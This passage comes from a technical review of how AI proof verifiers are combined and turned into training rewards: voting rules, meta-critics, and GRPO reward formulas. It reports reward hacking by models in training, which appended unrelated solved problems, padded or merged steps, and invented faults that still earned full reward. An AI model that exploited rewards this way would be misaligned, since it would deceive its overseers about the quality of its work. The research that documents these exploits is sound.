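At a 2% false-alarm rate, requiring a second objection lowers the detection rate by only three points and saves most of the sound proofs that a single objection would reject. At a 10% rate, even requiring three objections rejects almost a fifth of sound proofs. If false alarms clustered, requiring a second objection would help less, because a sound proof that received one mistaken objection would often receive another.

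*One-Sided Verification Under Limited Expert Review* compared such thresholds on real proofs. A rule could reject no more than 5% of valid solutions, and the score was the share of invalid ones it rejected. To stay within that limit with 16 independent checks, a pessimistic rule would need a false-alarm rate of about 0.3% per check. These are averages over 2,000 random draws of 16 judgements:

| Verifier | Problems | One objection | All 16 object (unanimity) | Best threshold |
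|---|---|---|---|---|
| gpt-oss-120b | Putnam100 | over the limit | 19.7% | 38.4% |
| gpt-oss-120b | Hard2Verify | nearly always over the limit | 33.3% | 69.2% |
| gpt-oss-120b | FirstProof-Eval | over the limit | 29.8% | 35.9% |
| GPT-5-mini | Putnam100 | over the limit | 34.6% | 58.1% |
| GPT-5-mini | Hard2Verify | 82.9% | 50.9% | 82.9% |
| GPT-5-mini | FirstProof-Eval | over the limit | 32.3% | 42.6% |

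One objection was the right threshold only for GPT-5-mini on Hard2Verify. The same verifier broke the limit on the other two sets, so success on one set doesn't justify using the rule on another. The researchers chose the best threshold using the known labels of the test solutions. A developer wouldn't have those labels for new problems, so the last column is somewhat optimistic. On all three sets, having a model validate each objection before counting it worked better than any of these thresholds.

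The share of checks that object to a proof can help separate good proofs from bad ones even when all of them would pass a majority vote. If 30% of checks object to a flawed proof and 2% object to a sound one, both pass the vote, but averaging ranks the sound one higher. This may be why Mahdavi and colleagues found averaging useful for choosing the best of several proofs, even though a majority vote of five did not stop GPT-5 from accepting bad ones. The gains from averaging continued up to about 32 judgements per proof.

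### Why majority voting still helped on ProcessBench

Majority voting improved most of the judges tested on ProcessBench and the labels that Rahman and colleagues used for training. These results are compatible with its failure on hard proofs, because errors in hard proofs are harder to see. ProcessBench's problems range from grade-school to olympiad level, and its solutions come from older, weaker models. Pandit and colleagues estimate that 10.3% of its questions are open-ended, compared with 78.5% in Hard2Verify. At finding the first error, Qwen2.5-Math-PRM-72B scored 78.3 on ProcessBench and 37.3 on Hard2Verify.

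A verifier can thus be strong enough for majority voting on one set of problems and too weak on another. Qwen3-32B catches only 36% of wrong steps on Hard2Verify, yet majority voting improved its labels on the easier problems that Rahman and colleagues used.

The verifiers also made different kinds of mistakes. On the Omni-MATH part of ProcessBench, voting removed about a third of the 7-billion-parameter GenPRM's false alarms, whereas a pessimistic rule could only have added more. On Hard2Verify, most language-model verifiers already pass more than 90% of correct steps, so majority voting has few false alarms to remove and can't recover the many errors they miss. Voting didn't help the smallest GenPRM catch errors in ProcessBench's grade-school problems either, and made it miss slightly more.

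Finally, the tests measure different things. Huang and colleagues score only the verdict, whereas on ProcessBench a verifier must find the first wrong step. A pessimistic rule is bad at this because one false alarm at an earlier step gives the wrong location. Suppose the error is at step 6, and each step gets 15 checks that each wrongly flag a sound step 2% of the time. If the false alarms are independent, the chance that none of the five earlier steps is flagged is 0.98^75, or about 22%. A majority vote on each step would almost never flag those steps, though it might also miss the error at step 6.

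## What does a meta-critic add, and what does it cost?

A meta-critic has worked best at filtering out mistaken objections. This can make the pessimistic rule usable with a verifier that raises many false alarms. The case for using a meta-critic instead of a vote is weaker because, although it needs far fewer model calls than 16 verifications, it has improved training labels less.

### Three calls instead of sixteen

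The meta-critique that Rahman and colleagues tested takes three calls to the same verifier, with a different prompt each time:

1. Verify: the model checks the solution in the usual way.
2. Criticise: the model reads that verification and looks for missed errors, false alarms, bad reasons behind a correct label, and a verdict that doesn't fit the step labels.
3. Merge: the model combines the verification and the criticism into one improved verification.

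In Tim's streaming problem, suppose the first call marks step 3 correct, where the solver priced the bundle at 8 dollars. The second call might recheck the problem and point out that each service costs 10 dollars and the bundle costs 16. The third call would then mark step 3 incorrect for that reason. The merge prompt instructs the model not to mention the critique and to add reflective wording, so the result reads as though one checker had second thoughts.

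The researchers also tested a hybrid that runs 16 verifications, picks one by outcome consistency, and then criticises and merges it, for a total of 18 calls.

On ProcessBench, the meta-critique averaged 65.8 with the PRM and 62.1 with the PRM-CoT. The hybrid averaged 66.9 and 63.7. This table compares the gains over a single verification, in F1 points:

| Method | Calls per solution | Gain, PRM | Gain, PRM-CoT | Gain per extra call (PRM, PRM-CoT) |
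|---|---|---|---|---|
| Single verification | 1 | – | – | – |
| Meta-critique | 3 | 1.9 | 2.3 | 0.95, 1.15 |
| Outcome consistency | 16 | 2.7 | 5.2 | 0.18, 0.35 |
| Step consistency | 16 | 3.6 | 5.9 | 0.24, 0.39 |
| Hybrid | 18 | 3.0 | 3.9 | 0.18, 0.23 |

The meta-critique gains the most per call, but this comparison is biased in its favor because the first few verifications in any vote help more than later ones. A fair test would compare it with a vote of three verifications, but Rahman and colleagues did not run that test.

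Their label-accuracy figures allow a rough estimate of what three votes would achieve. Sixteen votes improved the labels about as much as four independent votes would, which implies a correlation of about 0.2 between verifications. At that correlation, three votes would be equivalent to about two independent ones and give roughly 40% of the gain from 16. If ProcessBench scores rise in proportion, the PRM would gain 1.4 points and the PRM-CoT 2.4, almost the same as with the meta-critique. Three verifications would also use somewhat less compute than the meta-critique, because its critique and merge prompts contain the earlier outputs as well as the problem and solution.

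### When a correction does harm

A vote removes random mistakes but not those that most verifications share. A meta-critic can overturn a shared mistake with only one good argument. But when the critic is the same model as the verifier, it may accept the same faulty step that the verifier did. It may also replace a correct judgement with a wrong one.

Whether criticism helps overall depends on how good the verification already is. Let p be the chance that a step label is right, g the chance that the critic repairs a wrong label, and h the chance that it spoils a right one. After criticism, the label is right with probability

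p′ = p(1 − h) + (1 − p)g

This is an improvement only if g/h is greater than p/(1 − p). For example, a critic that repairs 30% of wrong labels and spoils 5% of right ones would raise accuracy from 76% to 79% when applied to labels like those from a single verification, but lower it from 89% to 88% when applied to labels like those from step consistency. In practice the second result could be worse, because the mistakes that remain after a vote are those the model makes repeatedly, and a critic based on the same model is less likely to repair them.

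This could explain the hybrid's disappointing results. Adding the meta-critique to outcome consistency raised the PRM's average by 0.3 points and lowered the PRM-CoT's by 1.3. On OlympiadBench, it lowered the PRM's score by 3.2 points and the PRM-CoT's by 2.2. On GSM8K's grade-school problems, it raised them by 1.9 and 0.5 points, respectively. Neither change in the average is much larger than the standard error of about 0.9 points, so chance could account for both.

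If the PRM-CoT really does perform worse, the rewritten reasons may be the cause, since the PRM doesn't learn from them. The merge prompt includes instructions to add insights and fuller explanations even when the critique contains no objections. The PRM-CoT may therefore be learning to write padding, or to express doubts that never change a label.

### What DeepCritic gained from second thoughts

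Yang, Chen and colleagues (2025) used a similar three-part procedure in *DeepCritic* but checked the results against human labels. They asked Qwen2.5-72B-Instruct to judge one step at a time. A second call either examined the step from a different angle or looked for flaws in the first critique, and a third call merged the two critiques. They kept a solution only if the second round's judgements matched the human labels on every step.

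In the data that passed the filter, the second round had corrected 1,303 initial judgements, or 4.7% of the 27,806 steps. The share was higher among steps that contained errors, where the first critique had missed 565 of 4,100, or 14%. These figures don't show how often the second round changed a correct judgement to a wrong one, because the filter removed every solution in which it ended with a wrong judgement. Rahman and colleagues had no such filter, so any harmful corrections went into their training data.

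Yang and colleagues then trained a 7-billion-parameter model on about 4,500 of the merged critiques. Its F1, averaged over the four ProcessBench problem sets and two similar tests, rose from 34.1 to 54.1. Reinforcement learning raised this to 63.5 with automatically labelled solutions and to 67.1 with human-labelled ones. The first 20-point gain reflects longer reasoning and carefully filtered data as well as self-criticism, so it doesn't measure what the second round adds.

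After this training, a majority vote over eight judgements still raised the final model's score from 67.1 to 70.5. Learning to reconsider its own judgements had evidently not removed the random variation between the model's answers.

The paper's opening example also shows how persuasive a mistaken criticism can be. The problem asks for the smallest perfect square that is the sum of four consecutive positive even integers. The solver calls the first integer x, sets the sum, 4x + 12, equal to y², and claims that y − 2 and y + 2 must both be divisible by 4. An ordinary model accepts this step in two sentences. The trained critic works through the algebra, finds that y must be even, and wrongly rejects the claim as too strong.

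Yang and colleagues present this as a success, but the claim the critic rejected is true. Since x is even, 4x is a multiple of 8, so y² leaves a remainder of 4 when divided by 8. That makes y twice an odd number, so y − 2 and y + 2 are both multiples of 4. For example, 6 + 8 + 10 + 12 = 36 gives y = 6, so y − 2 = 4 and y + 2 = 8. The solver should have explained the inference, but the critic's stated reason for rejecting it is wrong because it doesn't account for x being even.

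### Can a critic beat the majority?

A critic can also read all the sampled verdicts together and decide between them. *RTLC -- Research, Teach-to-Learn, Critique* (2026) tested this on JudgeBench, where a model chooses the better of two answers. The same model that produced the verdicts then acted as the critic, listing the strengths and weaknesses of each, and it could overrule the majority. The critic and the majority disagreed on 24 items, and the critic was right on 18. If the critic had been no better than the majority on these items, it would have done this well only about 1% of the time. This is good evidence that a critic can recognise when a minority argument is better, though the test compared answers rather than checking the steps of a solution.

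*Scalable Oversight for Superhuman AI via Recursive Self-Critiquing* (Wen, Lou and colleagues, 2025) compared human critiques of critiques with a majority vote among first-round critics, at roughly equal effort. Thirty-two graduates answered multiple-choice questions, criticised pairs of answers, and criticised pairs of critiques. Each critique of critiques drew on two answers and two first-round critiques, so the full chain took about five units of work. The majority vote also took about five, because it used two answers and three first-round critiques.

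| Task (64 questions each) | Majority of three critiques | One critique of critiques |
|---|---|---|
| English reading | 60.8% | 60.9% |
| School mathematics | 86.6% | 90.6% |
| Chinese reading | 84.4% | 84.4% |
| Figure reasoning | 77.1% | 79.7% |
| Civil service exam | 84.9% | 85.9% |

The critique of critiques never did worse, but its largest lead was fewer than three questions. Most of the improvement over answering alone came from the first round of criticism.

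Language models gained less consistently. Qwen2.5-72B answered 63.3% of a harder set of mathematics questions correctly, compared with 61.7% when it criticised pairs of its own answers and 64.1% when it criticised those critiques. The smaller Qwen2.5-7B improved from 46.1% to 50.8% over the same stages. Wen and colleagues conclude that the models of the time had notable limitations in higher-order criticism. Stronger models may do better, but a developer shouldn't assume that prompting alone will make a verifier a good critic of its own work.

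### Training a verifier to find real faults

Shao and colleagues needed a meta-critic because of a weakness in how they had first trained their proof verifier, DeepSeekMath-V2. They trained the meta-critic with expert ratings.

That verifier writes an analysis of a proof and gives it a score: 1 for a complete and rigorous proof, 0.5 for one with minor errors or omissions, and 0 for one with a fatal flaw. During training, it received a reward for matching the expert's score s with its own score s′:

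R_score = 1 − |s′ − s|

The reward formula doesn't depend on the verifier's analysis. If a proof deserves 0, a verifier that scores it 0 gets the full reward even if every fault it lists is invented. A verifier could therefore learn to recognise proofs that look weak without identifying what is wrong with them.

To close this gap, mathematicians rated the analyses themselves. An analysis got 0 if all its objections were unreasonable and 0.5 if only some were. If every objection was sound, or there were none, it got 1, unless it had some other defect, such as a score that didn't match its findings. The team used these ratings to train a meta-verifier by reinforcement learning, then multiplied its rating into the verifier's reward:

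R = R_format × R_score × R_meta

The format term is 1 if the output has the required layout. For a proof with a fatal flaw, the other two terms work like this:

| Verifier's analysis | R_score | R_meta | Reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Score 0, real error | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Score 0, one real error and one invented | 1 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Score 0, only invented errors | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Score 1, no errors reported | 0 | 1 | 0 |

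Multiplying the two terms matters because averaging them would still have given half the reward to a verifier that assigned the right score but invented every error it reported.

The last row of the table reflects an unusual rule in the meta-verifier's prompt. An analysis that reports no errors counts as reasonable even if the proof has obvious ones. The meta-verifier therefore checks only the errors the verifier reports, not whether it missed any. In training, the score term makes up for this because an expert has already scored the proof.

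After the meta-verifier was added to the verifier's training, the average quality of the verifier's analyses rose from 0.85 to 0.96, while its scores remained as accurate as before. Better analyses are still useful, because DeepSeekMath-V2 uses them to revise its proofs, and an invented fault wastes a revision. But the same meta-verifier supplied both the training reward and the quality ratings, so part of the rise may come from the verifier learning to write what this meta-verifier rates highly. New ratings by mathematicians would be a stronger test.

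The team also applied meta-verification to the model that writes proofs. Without it, the model tended to call its own proofs correct even when the verifier easily found flaws, so training required the model to evaluate each proof after writing it. The proof's score made up 76% of the reward, and the other 24% depended on whether the self-evaluation gave the right score for valid reasons. A model that writes a fatally flawed proof gets 0.24 if it explains the flaw and nothing if it calls the proof perfect.

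### Confirming objections before counting them

As the proofs improved, experts could no longer label enough of them by hand. Shao and colleagues replaced the experts with a procedure that combines the pessimistic rule and the meta-verifier:

1. Generate n separate analyses of the proof.
2. For each analysis that reports a problem, run m meta-checks. The analysis is valid if most of them confirm its findings.
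3. Take the analyses that give the lowest score. If at least k of them are valid, give the proof that score.
4. If no analysis contains a confirmed problem, give the proof a score of 1.
5. In any other case, discard the proof or send it to an expert.

This procedure supplied all the labels in the last two rounds of training. The team reports that the labels agreed well with expert judgement but gives no figure.

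Confirming objections makes a verifier less likely to reject a sound proof. Suppose each of 15 analyses has a 10% chance of wrongly objecting to a sound proof. The plain pessimistic rule would then reject the proof 79% of the time. If a meta-check confirms one in ten of these false alarms, each analysis has a 1% chance of producing a confirmed false alarm. With k = 1, the chance of wrongly rejecting the proof falls to 1 − 0.99^15, or 14%.

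The meta-check doesn't have to be especially accurate to achieve this. If a single check judges an objection correctly 80% of the time, the majority of three independent checks lets through about 10% of false alarms and confirms about 90% of genuine objections. For a subtle error that each analysis finds 30% of the time, the results are:

| Rule with 15 analyses | Sound proof labelled flawed | Subtle error labelled flawed |
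|---|---|---|
| One objection, no meta-check | 79% | 99.5% |
| One confirmed objection (k = 1) | 14% | 99.1% |
| Two confirmed objections (k = 2) | 1% | 94% |

With k = 2, the procedure also sets aside 13% of sound proofs and 5% of flawed ones because only one objection was confirmed. Raising the threshold without a meta-check gives a worse tradeoff. With the same verifier, requiring three objections would reject 18% of sound proofs and catch 87% of the errors.

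A meta-critic adds a moderate number of calls because it checks only the objections. A sound proof receives 1.5 objections on average, so checking each one three times brings the total to about 20 calls. A flawed proof receives 4.5 and needs about 29 calls.

These figures depend on the false alarms being unrelated and the meta-checks making independent mistakes. If several analyses misread the same step in the same way, the meta-verifier may accept their objection every time, and the chance of wrongly rejecting the proof would stay well above 1% even with k = 2.

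Tests on real proofs support the idea. *One-Sided Verification Under Limited Expert Review* separates the search for errors from their validation. One prompt proposes errors after reading the whole proof and progressively smaller parts of it. Another takes a single proposed error and decides whether it is unreal, minor or serious enough to invalidate the proof. The table gives the share of invalid proofs that each method rejected while rejecting no more than 5% of valid ones:

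| Verifier | Problems | Voting | Proposing and validating |
|---|---|---|---|
| gpt-oss-120b | Putnam100 | 38.4% | 70.4% |
| gpt-oss-120b | Hard2Verify | 69.2% | 84.7% |
| gpt-oss-120b | FirstProof-Eval | 35.9% | 58.0% |
| GPT-5-mini | Putnam100 | 58.1% | 82.9% |
| GPT-5-mini | Hard2Verify | 82.9% | 85.7% |
| GPT-5-mini | FirstProof-Eval | 42.6% | 60.0% |

More votes would probably not have closed the gap, since going from 16 to 64 votes had brought no improvement with gpt-oss-120b on the Putnam problems. Some of the gain comes from the more thorough search for errors. But gpt-oss-120b also separated good cases from bad ones much better when it judged a specific proposed error than when it judged a whole proof. Its score rose from 0.68 to 0.90, on a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect.

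Training the validator helped further on two of the three problem sets. With gpt-oss-120b, training raised the rejection rate from 70.4% to 89.6% on Putnam100 and from 58.0% to 62.3% on FirstProof-Eval, but lowered it slightly on Hard2Verify. The training used reference answers to label the proposed errors, so it needs problems that someone has already solved.

### Checking the reasons against expert labels

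A meta-verifier has an easier job if it can see an expert's analysis. For *ADVANCEDMATHBENCH*, Kong, Wu and colleagues (2026) collected 888 model-written proofs at undergraduate and doctoral level and had experts identify the errors in each. Their meta-verifier, gpt-oss-120b, compares a verification with the expert's notes and rates it on a four-level scale. Its ratings agreed with human assessments 96.7% of the time. It might judge objections much less accurately without the notes, since it rejected only 38.7% of the invalid proofs when it checked them unaided.

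The comparison shows how often a verifier reaches the right verdict for the wrong reason. GPT-5.5 at its highest reasoning effort rejected 73.3% of invalid proofs, but only 55.1% when rejections counted only if the explanation agreed with the expert's. About a quarter of its correct rejections therefore gave a wrong or incomplete explanation of the error. The average drop across the 11 models tested was 12.3 percentage points.

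Kong and colleagues used these ratings as a reward to train a 35-billion-parameter verifier, and compared it with a copy that received a reward only for the right verdict:

| Training reward | Valid proofs accepted | Invalid proofs rejected | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (original model) | 76.1% | 51.6% | 61.5 |
| Verdict only | 65.5% | 67.3% | 66.4 |
| Verdict and reasons | 66.1% | 72.1% | 69.0 |

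Here, rewarding good reasons seems to have improved the verdicts too, which it didn't do for DeepSeekMath-V2. But the test had only 94 proofs, so a difference of 4.8 points in rejections is fewer than five proofs. Later changes to the training data made a larger difference. After the team added more difficult proofs and then repaired versions of flawed ones, F1 reached 79.1. Accepting a proof only if it passed all eight separate checks raised F1 to 82.1. The meta-verifier isn't used in that final decision, since a new proof comes with no expert notes.

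In the team's error analysis, GPT-5.5 wrongly rejected valid proofs in 95 cases. In 94 of them it was too strict, for example by treating a conventional omission as a serious gap. A meta-critic that distinguishes minor faults from serious ones could also remove many of these objections.

### Using meta-verification only to make training data

*An Open Recipe for IMO Gold* (Moshkov, Ge and colleagues, 2026) describes an Nvidia system that scored 30 out of 42 at the 2026 International Mathematical Olympiad, one point above the gold-medal threshold. The system used three versions of the Nemotron 3 Ultra model. The team fine-tuned one of them on 414,890 examples, including 236,360 verifications and 52,016 meta-verifications, which assess how reliable a verifier's judgement or a solver's self-evaluation is.

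The team did not use meta-checks during the competition. Two versions of the model each judged every proof eight times, and the system accepted a proof only if it got full marks in all 16 judgements. When training another version by reinforcement learning, the team followed DeepSeekMath-V2's reward design but dropped its 24% weight on self-evaluation. A strong system can therefore do without meta-verification in both places, though the team didn't test whether adding it would have helped.

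In an audit of 300 proofs, with a jury of models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic as the standard, the 16-judgement rule accepted 1.1% of incorrect proofs and rejected 81.3% of correct ones. A developer who needed training labels could hardly accept that many false rejections, and confirming each objection would be an obvious remedy. In a search for proofs, false rejections do less harm, because a rejected proof can still be revised or become the final submission, whereas a wrongly accepted one can end the search. A meta-check that dismisses objections can only let more proofs through. Lowering the requirement to 14 of 16 judgements raised the share of incorrect proofs accepted to 17.0%.

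The jury of other models gave a score of zero to one of the 25 proofs in the audit that the system had accepted. The proof depended on an invalid symmetry step, and a counterexample disproved its conclusion. The three versions of Nemotron had each judged this proof eight times, and all 24 judgements gave it full marks, so DeepSeekMath-V2's meta-verifier would have had no objection to review. The jury caught this error but, like the system's own verifiers, overrated the system's proofs of Problems 3 and 6 at the Olympiad.

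## How does the combined judgement become a reward, and does the gain survive training?

Two teams have trained mathematics models with rewards based on combined verifications, and both report better results than with a reward for the correct final answer alone. The voting's contribution is less clear. Rahman and colleagues did not run reinforcement learning with a reward model trained on single verifications for comparison. *CAPO* (Xie, Shi and colleagues, 2025) did compare votes with a single critique, and the single critique provided most of the gain on the largest model.

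### From a verdict to an update

In Rahman and colleagues' method, voting ends before reinforcement learning begins, and the reward model then judges each new solution alone. Before applying reinforcement learning to Qwen2.5-Math-7B, they trained it on 113,000 solutions from a larger model so that it would mark off its steps and final answer in the reward model's input format.

The training algorithm, group relative policy optimisation (GRPO), compares 16 attempts at the same problem. An attempt's advantage A is its reward r minus the group's mean reward μ, divided by the group's standard deviation σ:

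A = (r − μ) / σ

GRPO makes the tokens of an attempt more likely if its advantage is positive and less likely if it is negative. If four of the 16 attempts pass, μ is 0.25 and σ is 0.43, so each passing attempt has an advantage of 1.73 and each failing attempt has an advantage of −0.58. If all 16 get the same reward, every advantage is zero and the model learns nothing from that problem.

Dividing by σ can make a single wrong verdict very influential. Suppose all 16 attempts at a hard problem are flawed and the reward model passes one by mistake. That attempt gets an advantage of 3.87, more than twice what a sound solution gets when four of the 16 pass.

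### Four reward formulas

Rahman and colleagues tried four ways of using the reward model's output. In the first two, an attempt gets no reward unless it has the required format. The verdict y is 1 for "yes" and 0 for "no".

- Verdict only, which the team calls "process-aware": r = y.
- Step-augmented: r = 0.4 · k/n + 0.6 · y, where k of the n steps are correct.
- Selective advantage: this starts from the verdict-only advantage, then sets it to zero for correct steps in attempts with a negative advantage and for incorrect steps in the others.
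- Global step reward: each step of a K-step attempt gets +1/K if correct and −1/K if incorrect. The algorithm normalises these rewards over all steps in the group. A token's step advantage is the sum of the normalised rewards from its own step to the end, and the final advantage is 0.8 times the verdict-only advantage plus 0.2 times the step advantage.

Take a group of four attempts at Tim's streaming problem, each with five steps. Two are sound. One is the 42-dollar attempt, where steps 3 to 5 are incorrect. The last goes wrong only in the final subtraction. The 42-dollar attempt gets these advantages:

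| Formula | Step 1 | Step 2 | Step 3 | Step 4 | Step 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Verdict only | −1 | −1 | −1 | −1 | −1 |
| Step-augmented | −1.20 | −1.20 | −1.20 | −1.20 | −1.20 |
| Selective advantage | 0 | 0 | −1 | −1 | −1 |
| Global step reward | −1.8 | −1.9 | −2.0 | −1.6 | −1.2 |

In the last row, the group has 16 correct steps and four incorrect ones, so the normalised step reward is +0.5 for a correct step and −2 for an incorrect one. The rewards from step 3 onwards add up to −6, so the weighted sum is 0.8 × (−1) + 0.2 × (−6) = −2.0.

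The verdict-only formula penalises the correct price of cable at step 1 as much as the wrong price of the bundle at step 3. The step-augmented formula also penalises both steps equally, although it penalises the attempt with one bad subtraction less, at −0.78. Selective advantage does not penalise the correct steps. The global step reward penalises the step with the original error most, but it penalises step 1 almost as heavily because that step's total includes everything after it.

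### Results against known answers

With the verdict-only formula, PRM-CoT trained a better model than the known answers did. These are the percentages of problems solved with one deterministic answer each. The first column is the model before reinforcement learning:

| Benchmark | Before | Known answers (RLVR) | PRM | PRM-CoT |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MATH-500 | 79.0 | 83.7 | 82.8 | 85.4 |
| AIME 2024 | 3.3 | 26.7 | 26.7 | 30.0 |
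| AIME 2025 | 3.3 | 16.7 | 16.7 | 20.0 |
| AMC 2023 | 52.5 | 59.1 | 62.5 | 66.3 |
| OlympiadBench | 34.7 | 40.0 | 38.7 | 42.7 |
| MinervaMath | 34.2 | 37.5 | 37.1 | 40.1 |
| Average | 34.5 | 43.9 | 44.1 | 47.4 |

Each AIME set has only 30 problems, so PRM-CoT's lead on each is just one problem. The team also sampled 16 answers per problem, which gives a steadier measure. On that measure, averaged over the six benchmarks, PRM-CoT leads the known answers by 3.7 points, about the same as before, while the PRM falls about one point behind them.

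Some Qwen models improve even when the reward is unrelated to correctness, so the team also trained with coin flips as the reward. Accuracy stayed at its starting level, which rules out that explanation for the gain here.

Two things could explain how the reward model beat RLVR without access to the answers. It may reject solutions that reach the right number by bad reasoning, which RLVR rewards in full. It may also pass on knowledge from larger models, since a 32-billion-parameter verifier wrote its training data and the reward model has 14 billion parameters, twice as many as the model in training. The experiment can't separate these explanations. The second would limit the method's use at the frontier, where a developer has no stronger verifier to learn from.

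All the reward models in these runs learned from labels made by step consistency, so the experiment doesn't compare step consistency with outcome consistency in training. It also doesn't show whether 16 verifications per solution led to a better final model than a single verification would have.

### A better judge can give a worse reward

For comparisons between reward designs, Rahman and colleagues give averages over MATH-500 and the two AIME sets:

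| Reward | Average accuracy |
|---|---|
| PRM-CoT, selective advantage | 44.0 |
| PRM-CoT, global step reward | 41.2 |
| PRM-CoT, verdict only | 41.1 |
| Known answers | 38 |
| PRM, verdict only | 34.0 |
| Outcome reward model, verdict only | 33.5 |
| Coin flips | 29.7 |

The step-augmented formula did worst of the four, and the next section explains why. Selective advantage leads by 2.8 points, but one AIME problem changes this average by 1.1 points, so the lead amounts to two or three problems.

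The PRM scored slightly higher than the PRM-CoT on ProcessBench, but training with it produced a much weaker model. The size of the gap is uncertain because the averages in the table don't match the paper's benchmark-by-benchmark results. The table puts the model trained with PRM-CoT 7.1 points ahead. The benchmark-by-benchmark results put it ahead by 3.1 points on the same three benchmarks with one deterministic answer per problem, and by 6.8 points with 16 sampled answers.

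Rahman and colleagues suggest that the written reasons give richer feedback. But under the verdict-only formula, the model in training receives just a 1 or a 0 from either reward model, so the reasons can help only by changing which solutions pass. ProcessBench is a poor guide to whether they help, because it requires a judge to locate the first error, whose location doesn't affect this reward, and because its solutions are a fixed set written by other models. In reinforcement learning, the solutions change, and any type of solution that the reward model wrongly accepts becomes more common. A reward model that works through each step in writing may simply be harder to exploit in this way.

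*Unsupervised Process Reward Models* offers further evidence that more accurate labels don't guarantee a more reliable reward. The researchers trained one process reward model on human step labels and another on the same solutions without the labels, then used each for reinforcement learning. Models trained with the first quickly learned to exploit it. Models trained with the second exploited it less often and less severely, and ended up more accurate. With Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B, training with the unsupervised reward scored four points higher than training with a reward based on known answers.

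### How models exploited the reward

Rahman and colleagues found three ways in which their models raised the reward without solving more problems.

The most damaging exploit was to append a solved problem. In one example, the model had to find how many minutes a walk takes, including a coffee stop. The correct answer is 204. The model worked out a walking speed, gave 2.5 as its answer, and then multiplied a small matrix by −1/2, which was unrelated to the question. The reward model gave the whole text full marks. With both the PRM and the PRM-CoT, the average reward reached its maximum within 50 to 100 training steps, while accuracy on MATH-500 fell almost to zero. The outcome reward model did not fail until about step 400.

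A format rule fixed this. An attempt gets a reward only if it contains one answer section and one boxed result, with nothing after the answer. More votes on the original labels would probably not have helped, because the labelled solutions were ordinary attempts and are unlikely to have contained this trick.

A second exploit was to add steps. Under the step-augmented formula, a failed attempt with four correct steps and one incorrect step earns 0.4 × 4/5 = 0.32. If the model splits the four correct steps into 19, the same attempt earns 0.4 × 19/20 = 0.38. GRPO magnifies this 0.06 gain when every attempt at a problem fails. If half the group earns 0.32 and half earns 0.38, the padded attempts get an advantage of +1 and the others get −1, the same as if the padded attempts had solved the problem and the others had not.

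In one example, the solution to a number-base problem grew from 19 steps to 39 between training steps 80 and 270. Both versions reach the correct answer, 70. The longer one uses its first ten steps for work the shorter one did in three. It also makes a new mistake, listing 14 among the divisors greater than 16 before discarding it.

Selective advantage led to even more padding when the team used it without a penalty on steps. PRM-CoT flagged few errors in very long solutions, and the formula removes the penalty from every step marked correct, so a long failed attempt with no flagged steps receives no penalty.

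The global step reward had the opposite effect, and models began to write whole solutions as a single step. In a sound five-step solution, each step gets a reward of 0.2 before normalisation, and the tokens of the last step get credit only for that 0.2. If the solution has only one step, every token gets credit for the full 1.0.

The team says "step penalties" remedy both padding and merging but never defines the penalties, so the 44.0 for selective advantage is hard to reproduce. The verdict-only formula avoids both problems without a penalty because it doesn't depend on the number of steps. Its accuracy is similar to that of the global step reward, so it looks like the safer starting point.

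### Voting on critiques during training

Xie and colleagues combine critiques while the model is training. A large general-purpose model, either Qwen2.5-72B-Instruct or Llama-3-70B-Instruct, reads each new attempt and lists the incorrect steps. It does this four times in the main experiments, and a pooling rule decides which steps to penalise. Each token t then gets the reward

R(t) = C · r − P · 1[t is in a flagged step]

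where r is 1 if the final answer is correct and 0 if not, C = 2 and P = 1:

| | Step not flagged | Step flagged |
|---|---|---|
| Correct final answer | +2 | +1 |
| Wrong final answer | 0 | −1 |

The critic's prompt contains an instruction not to mark a step incorrect just because it uses an earlier wrong result. In the 42-dollar attempt, a critic that follows this instruction flags only step 3, so that step gets −1 and the others get 0.

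The algorithm then normalises the rewards over all tokens in the group. Suppose the group consists of this attempt and one sound attempt, and all steps are equally long. Tokens in the sound attempt then have an advantage of 0.97, those in the flagged step −1.67, and those in the failed attempt's other steps −0.79. Training still discourages the correct steps of a failed attempt, but about half as much as the error.

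The balance between C and P affects accuracy. With Qwen2.5-1.5B, the average score on three mathematics benchmarks was 30.2 for P = 1, 29.3 for P = 0.1 and 29.5 for P = 2. At P = 2, a flagged step in a correct solution earns 0, the same as a sound step in a wrong one. At P = 5, the average fell to 26.2. The model had learned to write long strings of easy, correct steps, so its reward per token rose while its accuracy fell. Rahman and colleagues saw similar padding. But longer solutions aren't always a sign of exploitation. With P = 1, Qwen2.5-7B's solutions also grew longer, and its accuracy improved.

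### Did the pooling rule matter?

Xie and colleagues tested four pooling rules and a single deterministic critique. Their "majority" means at least half, so two flags out of four are enough. The average rule multiplies the penalty by the share of critiques that flag the step. The scores are averages over three mathematics benchmarks for Llama-3-1B and four for Qwen2.5-7B:

| Reward | Penalty if two of four critiques flag a step | Llama-3-1B | Qwen2.5-7B |
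|---|---|---|---|
| Final answer only | – | 13.4 | 31.2 |
| One critique | – | 13.9 | 34.4 |
| Pessimistic rule ("union") | 1 | 14.0 | 35.0 |
| Majority | 1 | 13.9 | 34.8 |
| Average | 0.5 | 14.2 | 34.2 |
| Unanimity rule ("intersection") | 0 | 15.7 | 33.7 |

On Qwen2.5-7B, one critique added 3.2 points to the final-answer reward, and the best pooling rule added only 0.6 more. The unanimity rule was best for the smaller model and worst for the larger one. A majority beat a single critique by 3.1 points on Llama-3-3B and by 0.2 on Qwen2.5-1.5B, the two other models the team trained. More than half of the 3.1-point gain came from one benchmark, AMC 2023.

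These differences are hard to tell from noise. The versions with critiques varied by 0.5 points or less over three runs, but these seem to be repeated evaluations of one trained model, not separate training runs. The paper also reports results for Qwen2.5-7B with the unanimity rule in two places, and the results differ. The mathematics averages are 33.7 and 33.1, and the averages on three general reasoning benchmarks are 41.2 and 42.9. The 1.7-point gap on general reasoning is larger than any difference between the pooling rules on those benchmarks.

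Xie and colleagues suggest that small models need strict correction while larger ones benefit from more freedom to explore. This explanation depends on a description of the "intersection" rule that contradicts their formula. Under the formula, a step gets a penalty only if every critique flags it, which makes intersection the most lenient rule. Their appendix describes it as the strictest, with a positive reward only for steps that every critique approves. That would be the pessimistic rule, which they tested separately with different results, so they probably used the formula. If so, the smallest model did best with the fewest penalties, which is the opposite of their explanation.

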